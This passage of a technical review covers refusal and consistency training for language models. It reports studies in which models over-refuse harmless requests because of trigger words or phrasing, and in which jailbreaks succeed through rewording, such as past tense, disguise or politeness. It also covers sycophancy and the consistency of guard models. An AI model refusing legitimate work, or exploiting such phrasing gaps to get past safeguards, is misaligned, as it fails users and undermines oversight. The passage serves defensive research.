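| HEx-PHI | 84.6% / 87.9% | 0% / 0.3% | 2.1% / 3.6% |

The matched examples did far better on every harmless test, with about a ninetieth of the data, but the models trained on them fulfilled slightly more harmful prompts. This increase was larger when the researchers trained Llama 3 by reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning. The model then fulfilled 25.3% of the SORRY-Bench prompts with matched examples, compared with 8.2% with Alpaca.

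The paper claims that the matched examples brought refusals below their level before training, but its table doesn't support this. Refusals rose on every test except Qwen's mathematics test, where they stayed at zero. Refusals did fall in two results from other training methods, from 56% to 39% on JBench-B for Llama 2 and from 5% to 4.4% on Koala for the Llama 3 trained by reinforcement learning.

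The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a limitation they acknowledge. If the model avoids a request without using one of these phrases, the method counts the request as answered, whether it was harmful or harmless. The method could also count a useful answer as a refusal if it contained one of the phrases.

Trigger words don't easily explain the mathematics result. Xue and colleagues suggest that words such as "inject" and "drop" sound dangerous but are harmless in SQL, a language for working with databases. That may explain the refusals on database tasks, but a school problem about sharing apples has almost nothing in common with a harmful prompt. A general drift towards refusing, like the rise of b in the toy model, seems a more likely explanation. The mathematics refusals also depend on the training method. After reinforcement learning with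 the same Alpaca examples, Llama 3 refused no mathematics problems, but it still refused 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, which resemble harmful ones.

A smaller comparison gives better evidence for triggers, because it varies how closely the harmless examples match the harmful prompts. Replacing the triggers with their level 2 rewordings raised refusals on Koala from 21.1% to 54.6%. Level 3 rewordings raised them to 60.3%, slightly worse than with Alpaca. The share of harmful prompts fulfilled on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% with level 2 and 4.2% with level 3. Removing a single detail from the harmless examples lost most of the benefit, at least for this model and test.

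The way Gupta and colleagues filtered their training data may help explain why their mixed training only partly fixed over-refusal. To find helpful answers for harmless prompts framed like jailbreaks, they sampled four responses to each prompt and kept the prompt if at least one was not a refusal. The 8B model refused 17.5% of the time. If every prompt had been equally likely to be refused, only about one in a thousand would have drawn four refusals (0.175⁴ ≈ 0.0009), but the filter removed 9% of the prompts. Refusals were evidently concentrated on particular prompts, and the ones that triggered refusals most reliably never reached the training data.

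### The form of the refusal

Over-refusal also depends on what the model learns to say when it refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the harmful prompts the same and changed only the responses. They split each response into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They then fine-tuned base models, which had no earlier safety training, on 256 harmful prompts and 1,024 ordinary instructions.

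After training on statements followed by rationales, Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on rationales alone, it gave instructions for the balloon and still warned against blowing up a house. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B first and Mistral 7B second. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are collections of harmful prompts:

| Responses in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | AdvBench prompts fulfilled | MaliciousInstruct prompts fulfilled |
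|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% / 49% | 2% / 1% | 2% / 0% |
| Statement only | 48% / 56% | 3% / 5% | 2% / 1% |
| Rationale, then statement | 60% / 60% | 2% / 3% | 4% / 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% / 75% | 2% / 4% | 6% / 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 80% / 83% | 4% / 6% | 5% / 8% |

Removing the statement raised Llama's compliance with harmless prompts from 39% to 71%, and a more specific rationale raised it to 80%. An example of a specific rationale is that counterfeiting money is illegal, not just that "this kind of behavior" is.

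Compliance with harmful prompts rose by a few percentage points, much less than helpfulness did, but Mistral went from fulfilling none of the MaliciousInstruct prompts to 8% of them. With GPT-5.1 as the judge instead of Llama 3.3 70B, that figure was 1%, so part of the rise may come from the choice of judge. On four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, models trained on rationales alone were about as safe as those trained on statements and rationales.

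The order of the response probably matters because a model writes from left to right. If every refusal begins with "I'm sorry", the model has to decide whether to refuse before it has written anything about the request, whereas a response that opens with a rationale discusses the request first.

A fixed opening can make a model answer fewer harmless prompts even if the opening isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, close to the 39% it answered with refusal statements. With 15 differently worded refusal statements instead of the usual ones, it answered 55%. Repetition therefore seems to be part of the problem, though Llama still answered fewer harmless prompts with varied statements than with none.

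Rationales cut to one sentence, about as long as a refusal statement, still gave much better results than the statements, so length doesn't explain the difference. The pattern held for models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and for up to 2,048 safety examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the test prompts did not eliminate the difference.

Other fixed refusals have done much less damage. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model fine-tuned on fixed refusals refused only 9.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. It also refused only 76% of the harmful ones, so its safety training may have been weaker. Some of the gap could come from how responses were judged. Kim and Kim counted evasive or partial answers as refusals, which lowered one model's score from 81% to 71%. Human judges gave that model 74%, so the strict standard seems reasonable, but it is unlikely to explain a difference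 of about 50 points.

### The keyword experiment

Kim and Kim also tested directly whether refusal statements make a model react to particular words. They chose five words ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot") and 256 harmful prompts that each fell under one of them. They trained five versions of Llama 3.1 8B on these prompts.

In the "drug" version, the roughly 51 responses to prompts containing "drug" began with a refusal statement, and all the other responses contained only a rationale. The other four versions followed the same pattern for their own words. The researchers tested every version on 50 new harmless prompts for each word, such as a question about where to shoot a good photo.

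The share of harmless prompts answered was:

| Word in the harmless prompt | No refusal statements | Statements for this word | Statements for one of the other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

Each version answered fewer prompts containing its own word than any other version did. The harmful prompts were identical throughout, so the difference must come from the responses. The experiment is therefore stronger causal evidence than a comparison of finished models.

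The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because all five versions had about the same number of refusal statements. For "money", compliance fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in every version that had statements for some other word. Only the remaining six points, or three prompts out of 50, are specific to "money". Across the five words, the specific effect averages about 11 points.

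With 50 prompts per word, chance could explain some of the individual differences, but it is a poor explanation for the whole pattern. Only one of the 120 ways to match five versions to five words ranks every version last on its own word.

It's less certain that the models reacted to the word itself. Prompts containing "drug" are mostly about drugs, so a model could have learned to refuse more often on that topic. "Shoot" is a better test because a harmless prompt can use it in a different sense, and it had the largest specific effect, about 16 points.

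A separate analysis by Kim and Kim also suggests that single words can trigger refusals. They blanked out one word of a prompt at a time and measured how much this changed the model's uncertainty about the first word of its response. They sorted the influential words in 79 harmless XSTest prompts by hand. After training with refusal statements, a risky word such as "kill" dominated in 48 prompts, and a word with little meaning dominated in another 24. After training on rationales alone, words that conveyed the actual request dominated in 78 of the 79.

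### Whether rewording is to blame

Refusal fine-tuning never compares two wordings of the same request, so its side effects could come from refusals generalizing too widely and be unrelated to rephrasing. The experiments by Kim and Kim support this explanation, since they produced strong over-refusal without adding rewordings to the training data.

But rewordings can change which harmless prompts a model refuses. *WildTeaming at Scale* gives the clearest evidence, because its disguised harmful prompts are rewrites of its plain ones. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general instructions, plus different parts of the safety data:

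| Safety data added | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts in a jailbreak style refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| Plain harmful prompts | 58.2% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Disguised harmful prompts | 1.0% | 54.8% | 7.2% |
| Both kinds of harmful prompt | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Both kinds, with harmless prompts in both styles | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

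Training on the plain prompts caused almost no over-refusal. Training on the disguised versions made the model refuse more than half of the harmless prompts in the same style, though its refusals on XSTest hardly changed. The model had learned to treat the style as a reason to refuse, much as Gemini seems to have done after BCT.

Training on harmless prompts almost eliminated the problem in this experiment and preserved nearly all the protection against attacks. Gupta and colleagues had less success with the same remedy, but *WildTeaming at Scale* used far more data, about 50,000 harmless prompts in each style. Its test prompts also came from the same process as its training prompts, so the remedy might work less well on jailbreak styles from other sources.

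Adversarial training can make a model refuse a harmless request because of its grammar. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) examined R2D2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to withstand strings of text that attackers add to harmful requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions", and these stayed the same throughout training while the added strings changed.

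R2D2 answered 42.5% of 40 harmless requests written as commands, while the original Zephyr 7B, a similar model without this training, answered all of them. Seven eighths of each training batch was ordinary conversation, so generic harmless data didn't prevent these refusals either. Because R2D2's refusals were tied to command phrasing, it also answered some harmful requests when the user asked politely.

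Xhonneux and colleagues trained other models against small disturbances to the numbers that represent each word. Those models answered 65 to 100% of the same 40 requests. But a version of Zephyr trained this way refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions asked in the usual chat format, and R2D2 refused 308. Researchers often run MMLU without that format, which hides such refusals.

Politeness had opposite effects in these examples. "Can you help me" is a possible refusal trigger in Xue and colleagues' data, while "Could you please" got R2D2 to answer. A phrase becomes a trigger because it happens to occur often in the harmful training prompts.

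By the same reasoning, adding paraphrases of the harmful prompts might weaken triggers based on phrasing but strengthen those based on harmless content. If a developer rewrites the testimonial request ten times, "Can you help me" may appear in only one version, so it becomes less useful for predicting a refusal, but all ten versions still mention a video.

The closest test of the amount of rewording comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary conversations:

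| Rewordings as a share of the training data | Reworded attacks that succeeded | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Raising the rewordings' share of the training data above 5% gave the model no further protection, but nearly tripled over-refusal. The researchers raised the share by cutting the number of ordinary conversations from about 19,300 to about 900, while keeping the number of rewordings at 394. The result shows that a model needs enough ordinary data alongside its refusals, but the researchers didn't test the effect of adding more rewordings.

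A direct test would train models on one, five and twenty paraphrases of each harmful request, with the same harmless data and the same total weight on refusals. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) provides roughly 10,000 prompts in groups of close paraphrases, so researchers could measure the outcome by counting how often a model answers one wording and refuses another. However, the prompts had to score between 0.30 and 0.70 on an automatic measure of safety, so they are borderline cases and some refusals may be justified.

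### Reasons and partial answers

The results on rationales suggest that it may help to train models to consider a request before deciding whether to refuse it. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) fine-tuned models to reflect on safety before answering. These models refused fewer harmless prompts than models with standard fine-tuning and were about as safe on harmful ones.

OpenAI uses a method of this kind called deliberative alignment. A model first answers safety-related prompts with the written content policy included in the prompt. OpenAI then trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without the policy in the prompt, so it learns to apply the policy from memory.

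Reasoning of this kind can still depend on wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, which had this training, with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model fully answered the request phrased like an engineering problem but refused the blunter one, after reasoning that the policy did not allow such instructions.

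Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the response instead of the intent behind the prompt. During reinforcement learning, each response earns

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a bare refusal has a helpfulness of 0.1. If the request is dangerous, a full answer earns 1 × 0 = 0 and a bare refusal earns 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A response that withholds the dangerous details but offers safe advice might earn 0.6. For a harmless request with alarming words, the full answer earns 1 and the refusal still earns only 0.1, so the reward discourages refusing because of a trigger. This depends on the graders, since one that reacted to alarming words itself would teach the model to do the same.

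Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful on 53% of prompts and the other model more helpful on 30%. The difference was similar between GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, and o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

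These results don't show how much over-refusal fell. In automatic grading of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, helpfulness rose only slightly on harmless requests. It rose most on malicious ones, by more than one point on a four-point scale, because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of a bare refusal. Another test used 620 prompts about biological risks, including harmless look-alikes. Helpfulness rose by about half a point overall, but the paper doesn't report a separate refusal rate for the look-alikes.

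The gain on harmless requests may be small partly because OpenAI's models already refused few of them. The highest refusal rates in the trigger experiments come from small models with narrow safety training, and commercial assistants refuse far fewer harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, refused only about a tenth of the harmless XSTest prompts before Irpan and colleagues trained it further. None of these experiments measured over-refusal in the frontier models of late 2026.

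## Learning the training rewordings instead of the meaning

A model can give consistent answers across the kinds of rewording used in training but still often change its answer when a user phrases the question in a new way. The consistency may also fail to carry over to questions on subjects not covered in training.

A model that learns the training rewordings instead of the meaning changes an answer it should keep. This is the opposite of excessive invariance, but one model can make both errors. Suppose every training question that mentions "dog" and "chicken" has the answer yes, and every paraphrase keeps both words. A model could fit this data by answering yes when both words appear and no otherwise. It would then wrongly answer no to "My spaniel is begging for leftover roast poultry, is that all right?" and yes to "Can my dog eat cooked chicken bones?". A test with paraphrases like those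 in training would not reveal either mistake.

### Early evidence from images

Developers usually train image classifiers on randomly shifted and resized crops of each photograph, so that an object's position and size won't affect the answer. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) found that moving or resizing a photograph by a single pixel could change a network's answer as much as 30% of the time.

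Most photographers center their subject, and the networks were very stable on photographs like this, but they changed their answers nearly 30% of the time on the least typical photographs. Azulay and Weiss point out that the training loss only rewards a network for handling shifted versions of the training images. Adding more kinds of shifts and resizing to the training data helped mainly within the range used in training.

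Later work found a similar but sometimes less severe pattern. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) found that networks trained on rotated images gave stable outputs for images like those in training but could fail to do so for others. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) found that learned invariance carried over to new kinds of images, but only mildly.

*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia et al., 2023) examined small networks that had learned to recognize digits in four orientations. A network trained with augmentation reached 94.0% accuracy, close to the 94.6% of a network with rotation invariance built in. But the network trained with augmentation relied on different parts of a digit in each orientation, scoring only 0.17 on a measure where 1 means it used exactly the same parts. Its invariance quickly broke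 down as the researchers blended pictures of clothing into the digits.

They then added a penalty for inconsistent outputs. The match rose to 0.95 and the invariance held on the clothing pictures, but accuracy fell to 87.9%. The networks also became less sensitive to changes that the penalty did not target.

A linear model shows how this could lead to excessive invariance. Let the output be Wx, and let ε be the difference between an image and its rotated version. Training on the penalty alone turns the initial weights W₀ into

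W = W₀ ( I − εεᵀ / ‖ε‖² )

where I is the identity matrix. The new weights give no response to ε, as intended. But they also give no response to the part of any other change that points in the same direction as ε. A change that matters therefore loses some of its effect if it resembles the harmless one. In this linear model, changes at right angles to ε keep their full effect, so the general loss of sensitivity is an experimental finding about small networks.

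### On-policy consistency training

Han and colleagues argue that BCT leads language models to memorize the surface forms of their training data. BCT's target responses are fixed, so during training the model always continues text from one of them, but in use it continues text it wrote itself. If it opens a response with "You're right", it may be in a situation that no training example covered.

Their alternative, on-policy consistency training, uses responses from the current version of the model:

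1. The model in training reads the wrapped prompt and writes a response.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt and assigns a probability to each word of that response.
3. Training makes a word less likely if the frozen copy gave it a lower probability than the current model did, and more likely in the opposite case.
4. The process repeats with fresh responses, so the training text changes as the model does.

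For the word yⱼ, the difference between the two models is

δⱼ = log p( yⱼ | t(x), y₁ … yⱼ₋₁ ) − log p₀( yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁ )

Here p is the current model's probability and p₀ is the frozen copy's. The average of δⱼ over words that the current model writes is the reverse KL divergence. It is called "reverse" because the words come from the current model. BCT uses words from the original model instead.

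Suppose a user suggests that cooked chicken bones are safe, and the current model begins its answer with "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20% of the time. On the clean prompt, the frozen copy's probabilities are 10% for "Yes" and 90% for "No". The difference in log probability is log(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 for "Yes" and log(0.2/0.9) = −1.50 for "No", so training makes "Yes" less likely and "No" more likely. The average difference, weighted by the current model's probabilities, is 0.8 × 2.08 − 0.2 × 1.50 = 1.36. It reaches zero only when both models give the same probabilities.

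Training on samples from the current model (on-policy training) may also protect its other abilities. *RL's Razor* (2025) presents evidence that on-policy training keeps a model closer to its starting point, and that the model's distance from that point reliably predicts how much it forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with on-policy data, but the correlation between distance and forgetting was only 0.52.

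### Results on sycophancy

Han and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, then tested them on 2,000 new questions. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the model chose the user's wrong answer. The second is how many percentage points the suggestion added to that rate.

| Model | Before training | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
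| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% / 10.3 | 12.9% / 6.6 | 8.6% / 2.5 |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% / 13.3 | 12.0% / 6.6 | 8.9% / 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% / 5.6 | 8.7% / 3.3 | 6.7% / 1.2 |
| Average | 15.4% / 9.7 | 11.2% / 5.5 | 8.1% / 2.4 |

The models would have chosen the same wrong answer about 5.7% of the time without any suggestion, so the second figure is the better measure of invariance. On-policy training reduced it by three quarters, and BCT reduced it by 43%.

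This is good evidence that on-policy training works better, but weaker evidence that BCT memorized wordings. The suggestions in both the training and test data ranged from hesitant guesses to appeals to authority. Han and colleagues do not compare BCT's results on familiar and unfamiliar suggestions, so BCT may instead have had a weaker effect on both.

### Familiar and new attacks

The jailbreak experiment does make such a comparison. The familiar attacks were of the same kind as those in training, though they involved different harmful requests. The new attacks were tailored to each trained model. These are the attack success rates:

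| Model | Familiar: before / BCT / on-policy | New: before / BCT / on-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6% / 0% / 0% | 95% / 16.9% / 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8% / 4.1% / 0% | 100% / 12.0% / 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2% / 0% / 1.1% | 94% / 0% / 0% |

BCT and on-policy training did about equally well on familiar attacks, but BCT did worse against new attacks on both Qwen models. A developer who tested only familiar attacks would have missed this difference.

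The paper gives conflicting figures for BCT against new attacks. The abstract gives a defense rate of 87%, but the results section gives an average attack success rate of 5% (a defense rate of 95%). The detailed results in the table above average to an attack success rate of 9.6% (a defense rate of about 90%). These results are the most credible because each corresponds to a whole number of the 83 requests tested (14, 10 and 0). On-policy training defends better than BCT whichever figure is used.

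Novelty may not fully explain BCT's failures, because the new test allowed up to 40 attempts at each request, while the familiar test allowed one. Success rates against the untrained models were also higher on the new test, at nearly 100% compared with about a third on the familiar one. Still, models trained on-policy withstood almost all of the same repeated attempts.

BCT's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b is also less impressive than it looks, because BCT made that model refuse many more harmless requests than on-policy training did.

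### Costs of on-policy training

On-policy training usually did less damage to general abilities, but the damage was not always small. This table shows the change in percentage points after jailbreak training, with BCT first and on-policy training second:

| Model | GPQA-Diamond (science) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −1.5 / +2.5 | −1.6 / −0.6 | −39.0 / −15.9 |
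| Qwen3-8B | −40.4 / −19.2 | −23.4 / −21.6 | −7.2 / −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −59.1 / −5.0 | −83.8 / −2.2 | −63.9 / −12.0 |

The phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title fairly describes gpt-oss-20b's science and mathematics scores, but not Qwen3-8B's, which fell by about 20 points in both subjects. All three models also became worse at following instructions. Offline sycophancy training lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on the three tests by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training lowered them by no more than about 7.

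On-policy training also caused some over-refusal. In a third experiment, Han and colleagues trained three models to answer a plain question as they would if their instructions included a relevant safety fact, such as the need for ventilation when using dry ice. They then tested the models on other subjects and included harmless questions. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the harmless questions fell from 0.89 to 0.81, where 1 means it never gave a bare refusal. The researchers attribute the drop to refusals on a few safety facts. The other two models scored at least as well as before training.

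### Fixed responses or too little variety

In the jailbreak experiment, BCT used one fixed response per request, while on-policy training of Qwen3-4B sampled eight fresh responses from the current model on each of 18 passes through the data, or 144 per request. Some of on-policy training's advantage could come from this variety rather than from sampling from the current model. A BCT run with many different fixed responses per request would help separate the two explanations.

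The safety-fact experiment gives some evidence that the source of the responses also matters. On-policy training did better than offline training on two of the three models and matched it on the third. For two of the models, on-policy training used one response per prompt while offline training used three, so at least one of the better results came from fewer responses.

Han and colleagues support their explanation by citing *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on fixed examples, with reinforcement learning (RL). In a card-based arithmetic game and a navigation task, models trained with RL performed better on new rules and images than models trained with SFT.

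Later work suggests that fixed examples may not be the main problem. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found that much of the failure to generalize came from giving every training example the same instructions. When they varied the instructions, the models generalized well to new ones without losing performance on familiar ones. Models trained on both varied instructions and worked reasoning matched or beat models trained with reinforcement learning in the paper's tests.

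*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified mathematical model. If a problem has K solution methods, offline fine-tuning generalizes to new mixtures of the methods that have a probability of at least 1/log K in the training data, while reinforcement learning generalizes to any mixture. This suggests that a few examples of an unusual phrasing style may not be enough for offline fine-tuning to generalize to it, though the proof is about solution methods, not rewordings.

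BCT can sometimes generalize far beyond its examples. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* tested prompts containing harmless facts about a person's life, which can lead a model to adopt that person's identity. After BCT on facts about Hitler alone, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model never adopted the identity of any of 44 figures. But the four test questions were among the 19 used in training, so the model may have learned what to answer to those questions, whatever facts came before them. The paper also reports that consistency training did not solve the problem when the facts came after the question.

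Another result from the same paper does not have this overlap. BCT on jailbreaks reduced the effect of users' wrong suggestions on Gemma 3 27B by 58%, although the training included no such suggestions. Strangely, it did not reduce jailbreaks. The training affected more than the wordings it used, but it is hard to tell what the model learned.

### Safety classifiers trained on paraphrases

A guard model is a classifier that checks whether another model's response is safe. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tried to remove this kind of inconsistency from six open guard models without using human labels.

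They had a small language model paraphrase each response and discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. The guard model then gave every version a safety score pᵢ, and the researchers combined the scores into one target p̂. Training minimized

(1/n) Σᵢ | pᵢ − p̂ |

Guard models trained with the simplest target, the mean, rarely changed their verdicts across rephrasings, but part of this apparent robustness came from their scores drifting towards "safe". For the larger models, no original response still scored 0.25 or less. Accuracy also fell slightly.

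Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose a target that depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose five versions score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.95. The mean is 0.57, which counts as safe even though most versions scored as unsafe. Because a few high scores pull the mean up, their method uses the 25th percentile, 0.35, as the target. When a few low scores pull the mean down, it uses the 75th percentile instead. This could be a mistake if the low scores came from the only wordings in which the guard model detected the harm.

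The researchers tested the trained models on ordinary paraphrases and on four styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate speech. Here the flip rate is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict. It is an average over three groups of responses, those that originally scored as clearly unsafe, ambiguous or clearly safe. Each cell shows the figure before and after training with the improved target:

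| Guard model | Flip rate, ordinary paraphrases | Flip rate, new styles | Accuracy on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 49.7% → 40.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 35.9% → 38.5% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 45.5% → 26.0% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 63.1% → 42.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 54.9% → 41.8% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
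| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 52.3% → 30.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |
| Average | 36.1% → 14.9% | 50.2% → 36.6% | 66.3% → 67.9% |

The average flip rate fell by 59% on ordinary paraphrases but by only 27% on the new styles. Some of the benefit carried over to unfamiliar wording, but much of it was limited to the kind of paraphrase used in training. Granite Guardian 8B became slightly less consistent on the new styles. For three of the six models, flips on the new styles became more common among responses that originally scored as clearly safe.

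These averages exaggerate how often guard models change their verdicts, because the three groups count equally regardless of size. Before training, ordinary paraphrases flipped fewer than 1% of the clearly safe responses. Training also changed the scores, so the groups do not contain exactly the same responses before and after it.

Accuracy on BeaverTails, a test with human safety labels, rose by 1.6 percentage points on average. The paper's figure of about 2.5% is the relative increase. Both ShieldGemma models stayed below 50% accuracy on this two-way classification, even though their verdicts became much more consistent.

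Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. When the filter was tested on a separate set of sentence pairs, 64% of the pairs it accepted met the researchers' standard for similar meaning. Accepting only the filter's highest-confidence matches raised this to 92%, but excluded more than 90% of the pairs that met the standard.

For hate speech, even a close paraphrase can change whether a response is acceptable. One pair was "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" and "They should go back to their own country". Llama Guard 8B originally scored them 0.50 and 0.02, and training brought the scores closer, to 0.19 and 0.06. The original difference may have been partly right, because the first sentence could come from an immigration ruling, while the second is a familiar insult.

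Pinneri and Louizos did not test whether the trained guard models still changed their verdicts when a small edit made a safe response harmful or a harmful one safe. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose, which makes a general loss of sensitivity less likely, but BeaverTails does not consist of pairs that differ only by such an edit.

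## Ignoring users who are right

Consistency training against sycophancy treats a user's opinion about the answer as phrasing that should not affect the model's answer. But users are often right, and then their opinion is evidence. A model trained this way may learn to ignore users who are right, or even to avoid any answer a user names.

### How far a user's answer should move the model

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3, and C and D 0.1 each. A user who is right 70% of the time says B. If the user's mistakes fall evenly on the other options, this user says B 70% of the time when B is right and 10% of the time when any other option is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives

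P(B) = (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75

| Option | Before the user speaks | Bayes' rule | Invariant model | Model that expects users to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C and D, each | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The invariant model still answers A, although A is right only 18% of the time when this user says B. The model in the last column does worse, because the user's remark makes it more confident in A.

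Ignoring the user is exactly right if the user is right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing. In this example, B becomes the best answer once the user is right more than 36% of the time.

The users' suggestions in the training data affect which of these models the training produces. If users always suggest a wrong option and the target is the right answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives the suggested option zero probability. BCT has less of this problem because its target is the answer to the clean prompt, which the model can reproduce by ignoring the user. But if the original model is right 80% of the time, a wrong suggestion will match the target in only about 7% of examples, so the data would do little to discourage the model from avoiding the suggested option.

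A model can also learn the opposite habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. Africa and Mani fine-tuned a model on mathematics problems in which the user's answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. Afterward, the model confirmed wrong answers too.

### What the original BCT study tested

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, avoided training on users who were always wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 examples from three collections of reasoning and science questions, plus an equal number of ordinary instructions. In their main type of prompt, the user suggested a randomly chosen answer, which was sometimes right, because they wanted the model's reasoning to be independent of the suggestion rather than opposed to it.

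Irpan and colleagues report using the same dataset and setup for Gemini and Gemma, but they describe the user in their training prompts as preferring an incorrect answer. If that description is accurate, their data was more likely to teach the models to avoid whatever answer the user named.

Chua and colleagues tested their model only with wrong suggestions. Before training, it chose the suggested wrong answer 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% when nobody suggested it. After BCT, it chose the suggested answer 15.6% of the time, which is still slightly above 12.5%, so there is no sign that it had learned to avoid suggested answers. But the test can't show whether the model also stopped benefiting from correct suggestions.

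Their "Are you sure?" test has the same gap. After BCT, the model changed 17.0% of its right answers, down from 49.5%, but the researchers had removed every question that it got wrong at first. A model that had just become less likely to change any answer, right or wrong, would also do well on this test.

After BCT, the model did worse on tasks in which the right response is to follow text that looks mistaken, such as repeating a passage with its errors intact. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, and the researchers suggest that the model had learned to ignore instructions that seemed misleading. A control model, fine-tuned on its own answers to prompts without suggestions, fell to 49.5%, so roughly 4.5 points of the 7.4-point drop are specific to BCT.

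### Training models to resist and to accept

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested both sides of the problem. The persuasion in their training data came from other language models:

1. Two small models debated trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, they wrote several alternative replies, some trying to persuade and others told to resist or give in.
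2. Each reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it.
3. The researchers paired alternative replies that gave different answers, and marked the one with more points as preferred.
4. They fine-tuned models on the preferred replies, then trained them on the pairs with DPO.

One version of each model learned only from examples of resisting a wrong answer ("resist-only"), and another only from examples of accepting a right one ("accept-only"). A third learned from equal numbers of both, a method called persuasion-balanced training.

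Resist-only training looked successful when the other speaker was always wrong. In a test where an adversary argued for false claims, it cut the rate at which Llama 3.1 70B adopted them from 60.8% to 15.1%. Balanced training cut the rate to 22.7%, while accept-only training raised it to 85.8%.

The researchers then built a test in which half the conversations pushed the model from a right answer to a wrong one, and half did the reverse. These are the shares of questions that the models answered correctly afterward:

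| Model and training | Pushed towards a wrong answer | Pushed towards a right answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| Accept-only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% |
| Resist-only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, original | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept-only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
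| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

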